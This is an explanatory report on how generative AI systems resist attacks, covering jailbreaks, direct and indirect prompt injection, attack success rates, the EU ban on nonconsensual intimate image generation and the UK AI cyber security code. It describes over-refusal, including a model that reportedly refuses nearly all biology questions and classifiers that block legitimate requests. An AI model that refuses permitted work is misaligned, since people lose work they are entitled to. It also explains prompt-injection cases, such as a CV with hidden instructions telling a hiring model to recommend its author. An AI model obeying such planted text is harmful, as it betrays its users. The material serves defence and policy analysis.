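# Withstanding Known Attacks: What Robustness Requires of Generative Model Developers and Application Builders

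## Attacks, defenders and the meaning of "withstanding known attacks"

Generative models learn patterns from large collections of text, images or other data and produce new material of the same kind. The best-known type is the large language model, which takes in text and writes a continuation. Firms build these models into search engines, office software, customer service and programming tools. A person can make such a model misbehave by choosing its input carefully. For example, a chatbot may explain something its developer trained it to refuse, or an email assistant may forward private messages to a stranger. Many of the techniques are public, so anyone can try them.

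Two kinds of firm are responsible for defence. A model developer trains a foundation model, a large model for general use, and releases it or sells access to it. An application builder turns that model into a product by adding instructions, data, tools and an interface. One company sometimes does both jobs. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It notes that a weakness in one foundation model can affect a wide range of products, and that each product adds weak points of its own, such as the private data it holds. It uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand attack.

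### The path of one request

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the example of a tool that scores job applications for recruiters. Such a tool relies on a foundation model, which the model developer trains on large amounts of general data, then on sample answers and human ratings so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. The application builder chooses the model and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before all other text. In it, the builder instructs the model to score each CV against the listed requirements, be brief and never reveal another candidate's details. When a recruiter types a question about an applicant, the builder's software fetches the applicant's CV, and perhaps a reference or an email, and joins the system prompt, question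 and documents into a single text.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, lists the usual parts of that text: the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, descriptions of the available tools, the results of any tool calls, and whatever the software retrieved. The software splits all of it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and feeds them to the model in one stream. The output may be an answer for the recruiter or a call to a tool, such as one that books an interview. If it is a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A system that works in this loop is called an agent.

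No single party controls all of these stages.

| Stage | Who controls it | What an attacker can try there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model developer | Plant harmful material in the training data |
| System prompt | Application builder | Override or extract it with text that arrives later |
| Retrieved documents | Their authors, though the builder decides which sources to use | Hide instructions in a document |
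| User's message | User | Ask for forbidden output in a form that gets past the safeguards |
| Tools | Application builder, who chooses the tools and their permissions | Turn a misled model's output into a real action, such as sending a file |
| Output | Application builder, and the model developer too if it hosts the model | Smuggle data out, for instance inside a link |

Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, add the suppliers of data and computing power below the model developer, and observe that each party has different leverage over security. In the hiring example, the retrieved document is the difficult stage because the CV comes from a stranger with a strong interest in the result, and neither firm wrote any of it.

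### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets the model to produce what its developer has tried to prevent. For example, a recruiter might coax a hiring tool into writing malicious software. The harm usually falls on somebody outside the conversation. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the user is normally the victim. For example, a candidate might hide text in his CV that tells the model to recommend him.

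The security firm Preamble privately reported the flaw behind prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, according to Rijo, and the independent researcher Simon Willison named it that September. Willison (2024) still complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, and jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. His definition of prompt injection also covers a user who attacks the builder's instructions. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the case where someone other than the user supplies the prompt. They planted instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, and showed that the method worked against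 Microsoft's Bing Chat. NIST's taxonomy calls this "indirect prompt injection" and the user's own attempts "direct prompt injection".

The defences that make sense depend on who the attacker is. A developer can ban a user who keeps trying to jailbreak a model, but the author of a poisoned web page has no account to close. The victim of an injection has reason to cooperate with a safeguard, for example by checking a payment before it goes out, whereas a jailbreaker will click through any warning.

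Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative systems partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results, obtain private information, or enable a misuse that the owner has restricted. They also classify attacks by what the attacker can control: some of the training data, the queries, outside resources such as web pages, or the model's parameters. A jailbreak normally needs only queries. An indirect prompt injection needs only control of an outside resource, so the attacker may never have used the product. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter its parameters, for example to train away its refusals.

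### Why instructions and data run together

Programmers can prevent a similar confusion in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the form's contents to the database as data that it cannot run as a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) draws a parallel with the telephone network, where voices and control signals once shared a line and a caller could whistle commands to the switches. Engineers fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s.

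A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. It computes a likely next token from all the tokens so far, as David C explains, and nothing in that computation separates an instruction from a piece of data. Developers mark which parts of the text came from the builder, the user or a tool, and they train models to give the builder's instructions priority. This helps, but as Rijo points out, the ranking is only a preference and doesn't strictly separate one source from another.

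Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason inside the models. They trained small classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, which markers surrounded a piece of text, using the same neutral passages under every marker so that nothing else differed. When text that sounded like a user appeared inside the markers for tool output, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text, so style had outweighed the markers. The measured confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

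A model may resist a known injection attack because its internal activity represents the text as coming from a web page, or because the injected instruction resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely on this resemblance, which offers little protection against attacks that look new.

Firms defend in three main ways. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests or to disregard instructions from untrusted sources. A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed, so the software can block the disallowed ones. Permission limits restrict what the application can do, whatever the model outputs. A hiring tool, for example, might have no means of sending email. Refusal training is mostly the developer's work, while either the developer or the builder can run a classifier. The builder sets permission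 limits, because it alone decides what the model connects to. David C relays the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

### What "known" and "withstand" can mean

A rule or contract that requires a system to withstand known attacks leaves open what counts as withstanding and what counts as a known attack. A known attack can be one exact published input. It can be a technique, such as putting a request into code or spreading it over several messages, which can produce an unlimited number of inputs. It can also be a whole class, such as prompt injection, in which case injections that nobody has written yet also count as known.

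"Withstand" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the system blocks every attempt, that attempts succeed less often than an agreed rate, or that a successful attempt does little damage.

Suppose the builder of the hiring tool reads about a hidden sentence that has fooled similar products, and sets up a filter to delete it. The tool now blocks that exact sentence every time. Then a candidate rewords the sentence and gets top marks, so the tool has failed against the technique. David C warns against lists of banned phrases because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. Yet if the tool can only suggest a score, and a recruiter reads every CV before deciding, the candidate has gained very little, and the builder can fairly claim to have limited the damage from the whole class of attacks.

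Tests on real systems show the same gap. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, reports that the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time on an agent running a 2024 model, while the strongest new attack worked 81% of the time.

Models alone seem unable to block every attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, although success rates differed sharply between models. Vassilev and colleagues cite a supporting theoretical result that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. They decline to say how much risk is acceptable, because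 that depends on the use.

So the workable standards are a limit on how often known attacks succeed and a limit on the damage they do, and different firms are responsible for each. The developer can lower the success rate for every product built on its model. The damage depends mostly on what the builder has connected to the model.

### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. Having two definitions makes rates hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually count goals, and that some testers count a goal as met if any one of many tries works. They discuss a study that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The study gave its own attack 392 tries at each goal but scored only one response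 per goal for the older attack.

Repetition alone can open a gap like that. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 - *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 - *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 - (1 - *p*)^*k*

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance that every try fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 392 tries, that chance rises to about 98%. To limit an attacker with 100 tries to a 5% chance of success, a firm needs a *p* of about 0.05%, or roughly one success in 2,000 tries.

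Measured success rates tend to climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injection attacks on an older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate over five tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, where the formula predicts practically 100%.

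Unequal difficulty can explain such a shortfall. If each try succeeds 2% of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half, the average is still 1%, but the success rate after 100 tries is about 43% instead of 63%, because repetition doesn't help on the harder half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms the pattern on real prompts, including jailbreaks. The formula describes each prompt well, but the average success rate over many prompts can approach 100% far more slowly.

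Attempts can also depend on one another for other reasons. If the software makes the model always give the same output for the same input, repeating an attack gains the attacker nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. A defender who notices the early failures and closes the account lowers the attacker's chance of success. David C recommends logging failed tool calls partly because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right.

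An attack success rate also applies only to the setting in which it was measured. VentureBeat reports, from Anthropic's own tests, that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A builder who quotes the developer's coding result for a product that navigates web pages gives customers almost no information about how well that product resists attacks.

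A judge, often another model, must then decide which attempts succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time. A judge that is right on 80% of each system's outputs can still produce measured failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, if its errors are mostly missed failures on the first and mostly false alarms on the second.

### The cost of refusing too much

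A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block. Because most users are honest, these false refusals can far outnumber the attacks. Suppose a product receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its classifier catches 95 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. It stops 95 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests. If the builder makes the classifier stricter, it blocks more of both.

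This drawback is visible in current products. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded these handoffs on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. People who use the model for biology coursework would want to see that refusal rate reported alongside the attack success rate.

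Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on security and ordinary performance together. If one defence is better on both, the choice is easy. If one lets fewer attacks through and another blocks fewer honest requests, the measurements alone don't show which is better, and the firm has to decide whether letting an attack through is worse than blocking an honest request.

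## The EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to apply bans on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, the part of the EU's general law on AI that forbids certain practices. The bans cover apps built to undress people, but also general image generators if users can predictably get such images from them and their safeguards are inadequate. A firm can therefore break the law because its safeguards fail against techniques that people already use, which in effect makes resistance to known attacks a condition for selling the product in the EU.

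### How the Grok images led to the ban

In late December 2025, the social network X gave its chatbot Grok the ability to edit pictures. Users then made sexualised deepfakes of women and girls and shared them on X, according to iKNOW Politics. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, puts the number of nonconsensual intimate images in the millions. In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a formal probe of X and Grok. The law firm Paul Weiss also lists investigations by Ireland's data protection regulator and two British regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom.

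Until then, little in the AI Act required firms to stop their image generators from producing such pictures. Tech Policy Press described the existing safeguards as few, and they applied only to image generators that were, or were built on, the most powerful general-purpose models. Even then, the provider could choose whether to include intimate images among the risks it assessed. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, said "there was perceived to be a lacuna in the law" (Euronews, 2026).

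The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were already working on a package to simplify the AI Act and delay its rules for high-risk systems. Each added a ban to its own version. Brussels Signal (2026) reported their agreement in May and linked it to the outrage over Grok. The final regulation is dated 8 July, and firms had until 2 December to adapt their products.

### What the articles prohibit

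The new point (ba) of Article 5(1) bans "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of any AI system that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity. The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) likewise bans systems that make or alter child sexual abuse material, as defined in an earlier EU directive, with no exception for consent. Alexandersson (2026) notes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary published on the Swedish digital rights site Femte juli, that point (bb) applies even when the child is fictional.

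A new paragraph 1a narrows these points, which would otherwise outlaw nearly every capable image model, since nearly every one could produce such a picture somehow. Selling or launching a system breaks the law in two situations. The first is when making the material "is the intended purpose of the AI system". The second is when the system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it. Those safeguards must account for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and serve "to correct observed or reported misuse".

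Under the AI Act, a provider is the firm that puts a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A shop that makes its adverts with a badly protected image generator does not violate this article, though the firm that sold the generator may. Alexandersson's claim that private individuals are also covered is doubtful, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A private person who makes such an image is more likely to fall under criminal law, which the new bans leave in place.

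Both application builders and model developers can be "providers" of AI systems under the Act. A builder that sells an image app under its own name is the app's provider, even if another firm trained the model. A model developer is a provider in this sense when it runs its own website or app. The new ban applies to systems, and the Act treats a model without an interface as a component of a system. This makes the ban hard to apply to models that people download.

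### How good the safeguards have to be

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators explain their reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals are not themselves binding. Recital 12 of the new regulation explains what a provider must do and contains most of the detail on safeguards.

The recital allows providers to keep developing the technical ability to generate images, video and audio, but they may not sell a system that is meant for the forbidden material or lacks adequate protection against it. Content counts as "realistic" only if it credibly depicts the person's face, voice or body, however absurd the setting. The ban does not cover cartoons or nudes of unidentifiable people. It also does not cover medical imaging or virtual fitting rooms, provided that they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented. Brightening an existing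 intimate photograph is allowed, but editing it to expose more of the body is not.

The typical system intended for such material is the "nudifier", an app that turns an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, describes services that need only an email address and a photograph and offer the first few pictures free. Better filters would not make such an app lawful, because the law forbids its purpose. A service for consenting adults can still be lawful, but recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box that the uploader ticks would hardly be enough, since the uploader is often the person the law is meant to protect others from.

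**Foreseeable and reproducible results.** General-purpose generators fall under this second branch. A provider that lets users upload photographs of people and edit their clothing can easily foresee that some will try to make intimate images without consent. Grok would probably have met both conditions, since its users produced millions of such images. "Reproducible" seems to exclude a result that nobody can obtain again. It is less clear whether it covers a rare but recurring result that a persistent user can still obtain. The legislators specify neither a rate nor a number of attempts.

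Safeguards must be reasonable "for the specific AI system", so a firm with two products may need different measures for each. The European Union's legislators give as examples cleaning the training data, refusal training, safe prompt design, controls on outputs, checks on prompts as they arrive, classifiers and filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a procedure for acting on complaints. The list is not compulsory (the wording is "could include"), and it includes some measures that only a model developer can take and others that any application builder can take.

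Recital 12 treats measures as adequate if they both align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of the forbidden result. A provider that copies its competitors' measures satisfies the first condition at most. Köver writes that firms such as OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of a person, but that users can get round those blocks. A safeguard that fails easily does not meet the second condition, even if a leading firm uses it. The state of the art also advances, so measures that were adequate at launch can fall behind even if the product doesn't change.

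Paragraph 1a of the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. The recital's softer wording is more workable, since no known safeguard stops every attempt, but a court could give more weight to the article. Under either wording, the rule limits how often attacks succeed and includes little about limiting the damage afterwards. That makes sense for this harm, because a recruiter can check the scores of a hiring tool that has been misled, but no later check can undo a user's download of an intimate image of somebody else.

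**Demonstrable effect.** "Demonstrably" implies evidence, and in practice that means tests. Suppose a provider makes *n* independent attempts to get forbidden images from its system, and all of them fail. Setting the chance of such a clean result, (1 - *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% gives the highest success rate *p* that the test leaves plausible, which is roughly:

3 / *n*

If 1,000 test attempts produce no prohibited image, the provider can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of attempts succeed. At a 0.3% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times still has about a 26% chance of getting at least one image. At 0.05%, that chance falls to about 5%, but showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 attempts with no successes. These figures hold only if the test attempts resemble what real attackers do. Recital 12 doesn't specify a test or sample size, or call for an outside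 tester.

Testing a system for child sexual abuse material is legally problematic because a successful test produces a criminal image. Recital 13 addresses this through the "without right" defence, an exception in national law for people with a legitimate reason to handle such material. It specifically mentions red-teaming and evaluation that check a system's compliance with the ban. A provider still has to find out whether the country where it tests recognises the defence. The recitals contain no equivalent passage for intimate images of adults, but testers can stay outside the ban by using photographs of people who have agreed to the test.

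Providers must take into account "known and reasonably foreseeable misuse", including foreseeable ways to get round the safeguards "without significant technical modification". The attacker is always the user and the victim is the person in the picture, so these attacks are jailbreaks, not prompt injections. Sometimes no attack is needed because the system complies with a plain request.

The word "foreseeable" matters because, if the legislators had written only "known misuse", a provider could argue that it need only block the exact inputs that someone had published. But anyone can foresee that people will reword a published technique, so a provider that blocks only the published wording has probably not done enough. For the same reason, a test that only replays old prompts is weak evidence of compliance. It is much less certain how far foreseeability extends to techniques that do not yet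 exist. A provider could reasonably argue that a new attack was not foreseeable before it was published, but it would have a duty to respond once it was.

The duty to correct reported circumvention concerns known attacks most directly. When a provider observes a successful circumvention or receives a report of one, it should take adequate corrective measures, as long as these are reasonable for the system. Providers that keep control of their systems, for instance through a website, may also have to track and report misuse within the limits of privacy law. The regulation sets no deadline for the correction. It also doesn't specify whether the provider must block only the reported input or the whole technique behind it, though blocking only the input leaves a foreseeable misuse possible.

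**Open-source releases.** Whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A firm cannot repair copies of its model that others have downloaded, and the recital does not expect it to. Because this allowance appears in the sentence on corrective measures, it does not give the firm a general excuse for releasing a system without protection.

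### Three providers under the rule

Firms differ in which of the measures listed in recital 12 they can take. The table below sorts the measures by type of firm.

| Measure | Firm running its own image model | App using another firm's model | Publisher of downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning training data | Yes | No | Yes, before release |
| Refusal training | Yes | No, unless the developer offers it | Yes, but users can alter the result |
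| Checks on prompts and images | Yes | Yes | Can supply them, but cannot make users keep them |
| Usage restrictions | Through accounts and product design | Through accounts and product design | Mostly through licence terms |
| Abuse detection | Yes | Yes, within its own app | Only from outside reports |
| Correcting a reported failure | Can change the live model or its filters | Can change its filters; needs the developer to change the model | Can issue a new version, but old copies remain |

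**A firm running its own image model** has the least excuse for weak safeguards, because it trained the model, sees the requests and results, and can close accounts. If a journalist reports that a type of request produces nude pictures of real people, the firm can add a filter at once and retrain the model later. It can also measure the result, because it has the records needed to count attempts. Almost every item on the legislators' list is reasonable for such a firm, so it would need a good explanation for leaving one out. Size matters somewhat, because a start-up may be unable to afford the monitoring that a large platform runs, but recital 12 ties reasonableness to the system and does not mention the provider's budget.

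**An app that uses another firm's model through an interface** is a harder case, because its builder is responsible for the finished system as its provider but had no part in training the model. Under paragraph 1a, the *system* must have adequate safeguards, though the provider need not have made them all. The builder can therefore rely on the developer's refusal training and filters if they work inside its product, but it can't assume they do. The developer may have tested only text prompts, while the app lets users upload photographs. If the builder adds a one-click "change outfit" button, that is a feature the developer never examined.

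The safeguards a builder needs depend on what its app does. The builder of an app that redesigns living rooms can reject any photograph with a person in it and lose almost no customers. A swimwear shop with a virtual fitting room has to accept photographs of people, so it needs a classifier that checks finished images for exposed intimate parts, and it should test that classifier on its own product. If the model itself is at fault, the builder can add a filter or switch off the feature, but it needs the developer to make a lasting repair. The AI Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to provide information and technical help if the product is a high-risk system, but not otherwise, so the builder of an image app has to negotiate such terms itself.

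The ban can still affect the model's developer. If the developer also runs a consumer app on the model, it is the provider of that app. If it only sells access to the model, the ban affects it less directly, and a regulator would look first to the application builder. This is slightly odd, because a fix by the developer would protect every product built on the model instead of just one builder's product.

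**A publisher of downloadable weights** faces the most uncertainty. The AI Act usually applies lighter rules to open-source software, but Alexandersson points out that this exemption does not cover the practices in Article 5. He says that someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for making forbidden images can fall under the ban, but that it is not obvious whether publishing the weights alone can. The ban concerns systems, and weights are a model, which favours the publisher. But the recital explaining the ban mentions open-source releases, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. A publisher that packages its weights with a ready-made interface has a weaker case than one that posts only the weights.

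How much of the downloaders' conduct the publisher must anticipate depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification." Köver reads the new rules as making a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its protections, responsible for the result as a new system. That is fair when the modification takes real work. If a downloader can disable the protection in moments, it is hard to call the change significant, and the publisher would again count as having released a system without adequate safeguards. This is a serious difficulty because protections for open weights are technically limited and the publisher has to build them in before release.

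Civil society groups disagree about how far the rules should apply to open models. AlgorithmWatch, which Köver cites, warns against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by strangers. It fears that this would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on deepfakes of politicians, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ask for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models too. The two positions are partly compatible, because regulators can pursue a person who turns an open model into a nudifier without pursuing its original publisher. They conflict when the publisher could easily have made that misuse harder and chose not to.

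### Is the standard too vague?

The ban does not specify an acceptable success rate. Its terms "reasonable", "adequate", "reliably" and "sufficiently" are matters of judgement, and the fines are large. The regulation penalises providers whose filters let forbidden images through, but not those whose filters also block medical illustrations, artistic nudes and pictures of swimwear, all of which can be lawful. A cautious firm will therefore probably refuse too much. The loose wording could also bring back some of the discretion that Tech Policy Press had objected to in the older rules, which left providers to decide which risks were acceptable.

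The recitals address part of this. They state two conditions for adequacy, list measures that give firms a starting point, and require providers to be able to demonstrate the effect of their safeguards rather than rely on their own opinion of them. In recital 14, the European Union's legislators also defend "reasonable and adequate" as a way to keep the ban proportionate. The law requires sensible but not perfect protection for systems not intended to make the forbidden material. There is also a practical argument against setting a numerical limit. Success rates depend so heavily on how testers measure them that a limit of, say, 1% would mean little unless the law also fixed the test, and firms would then tune their products to that test.

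I would not push that argument too far, though.

 

Even without a fixed limit, regulators could describe an acceptable test in guidance, so that providers would at least know what evidence to keep. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, a press release of 2 December 2026, announces draft guidelines meant to explain how the bans apply. The draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027 and supplements general guidelines on prohibited practices from 2025. The Commission describes those earlier guidelines as non-binding, with the EU's Court of Justice having the final word on what the law means. Firms therefore have to build their safeguards before the new guidance is final, and well before any court has ruled on what "adequate" means.

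### Fines, supervision and first enforcement

The maximum fine for most firms is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a small nudifier business with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000. The lower maximum does not extend to small mid-caps, the next size category in EU law, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined the full €35 million under this ban.

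Supervision depends on who made the model and where the system is embedded. Köver describes supervision by national authorities, coordinated by the Commission's AI Office, which is accurate for an app built on another company's model. In Germany, the authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which reportedly received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. But under recitals 31 and 32, the AI Office generally has exclusive charge of a system when the same corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, and the Commission supervises systems embedded in very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission therefore supervises a chatbot like Grok inside a platform like X.

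When an AI system is built into a platform, regulators start with the risk assessments and audits that the platform already owes under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office can still investigate and fine the provider afterwards. If a national authority asks the Office to act on a system that the Office supervises, it has four months to announce that it will or explain why it won't. The European Commission says people can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court. An online tool takes complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises.

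The European Commission's first step, on the day the ban took effect, was to ask Meta, Google's search engine and the app stores run by Apple and Google how they assess and reduce the risk of spreading nudifier apps. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, so they do not test whether any image generator has adequate safeguards.

There are good reasons to begin with distribution. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with such material, 46 of them women. Manipulated sexual images of eight women were live on the sites. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to an image generator beside a person's biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm occurs on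 small sites, often outside the EU. They want the ban to cover gateway pages, and they want app stores, payment firms and web hosts to have duties of care. The careful wording of recital 12 will matter to a firm with European customers and a reputation to protect, but an anonymous operator abroad is more likely to be affected when app stores remove its product or payment firms stop handling its money.

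## The UK code and European standard on AI cyber security

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers the security of AI systems in general. It is voluntary and carries no fines. Provision 2.2 calls for systems "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The provision applies equally to firms that create AI systems and firms that deploy them. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, contains the same sentence. It comes from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three bodies that the EU recognises as standards organisations.

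### From voluntary code to European standard

The government planned to publish the code as voluntary rules, then submit it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. In a consultation in the summer of 2024, 80% of respondents endorsed this plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The final code has 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. It builds on guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023.

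ETSI issued the first version of the standard in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. After a three-month approval procedure, it adopted the European standard on 8 December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. Firms can choose whether to follow the standard, unless a contract or a law requires it.

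The wording of Provision 2.2 did not change in this process, and most of the differences are in the definitions around it. ETSI extended the deploying firm's role to include a system's "ongoing maintenance" and added notes on how the roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act. It also dropped the UK glossary's entry for "adversarial AI" but kept the one for "adversarial attack". That term means an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it makes errors or produces unintended results. ETSI's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase carried over from the British text.

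The definition of an adversarial attack is broad enough to cover jailbreaks and prompt injections, and it isn't limited to known attacks. Taken literally, provision 2.2 therefore requires a system to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The UK government intends to align its code with the European standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a January 2026 notice from the technology trade association. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* also describes an October 2026 amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

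### Why a builder can have both roles

The code assigns most of its duties to "Developers" and "System Operators". A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator embeds or deploys one in its infrastructure, or does so for other organisations under contract.

A firm that trains a foundation model is a Developer. The builder of a hiring tool is also a Developer, even if it trained no model, because it created a system. If it runs the tool on its own servers, it is a System Operator as well. A recruitment agency that buys and installs the tool is a System Operator, and its recruiters are end-users.

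In the UK government's typical cases, a software vendor that offers AI services to customers is likely to be a Developer, while one that only uses third-party AI components internally is likely to be a System Operator. The builder of the hiring tool therefore can't leave all the Developer's duties to the company that trained the model.

### What each party has to do

In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A firm that ignores a requirement breaks no law, but it can't honestly claim to follow the code. The European standard has the same main duties concerning attacks.

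| Matter | Developer | System Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Shall test whatever it releases | Shall test before deployment, with the Developer's support |
| Independent testers | Should use them | Should use them |
| Test findings | Should share them with System Operators | Can use them to plan its own tests |
| Threats the Developer cannot resolve | Shall tell System Operators | Shall tell end-users |
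| Poorly documented or poorly secured models | Shall assess the risk and add controls | Shall do the same, justify the choice in writing and share that document with end-users |
| Released models it intends to use | Shall re-run evaluations | Shall re-run evaluations |
| Permissions on other systems | Shall grant only what the function needs | Shall grant only what the function needs |
| Updates | Shall provide security updates where possible; should retest after major changes | Shall pass updates on to end-users |
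| Monitoring | Should watch for changes in behaviour | Shall log system and user actions; should analyse the logs |

A Developer must disclose a threat it cannot resolve, but sharing its test findings is only recommended. It could warn the hiring tool's builder that prompt injection remains possible without disclosing the measured success rate. The builder would then not know whether one malicious CV in five would work or one in a thousand. Similarly, a System Operator can meet the logging requirement by storing logs it never reads, even though they might show an attacker's failed attempts before one succeeds.

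The government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software firm Kainos, to explain how firms could meet each provision. Officials from the NCSC and the science and technology department reviewed every draft. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* advises a chatbot's builder to consider listing every system the chatbot connects to, with its permissions there, and asking a security specialist what harm it could do with those permissions. The builder should also work out what would happen if the chatbot used those connections in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. This is good advice because it starts from what the software can do and doesn't depend on predicting the attack.

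His advice on re-running evaluations is weaker. He says a chatbot's builder can either consult the model provider's evaluations or run its own when the model has a major upgrade. Reading the provider's results isn't really re-running a test, and those results may not apply to the builder's product. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, differ greatly between two settings.

### What would count as evidence

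Neither the code nor the European standard includes a test that a system must pass. Sotiropoulos deliberately left out how to verify conformity, reasoning that standards bodies have their own process for this and that the assurance industry has a role. His examples are optional, so a firm can meet the provisions in other ways.

He recommends threat modelling for provision 2.2, which means working out who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. The firm then chooses standard controls against those threats, documents each control and links it to a test case that checks whether it works. It also plans for monitoring and recovery. An auditor could trace each threat to its control and test result, but the firm would have chosen the threats and decided what counted as a pass.

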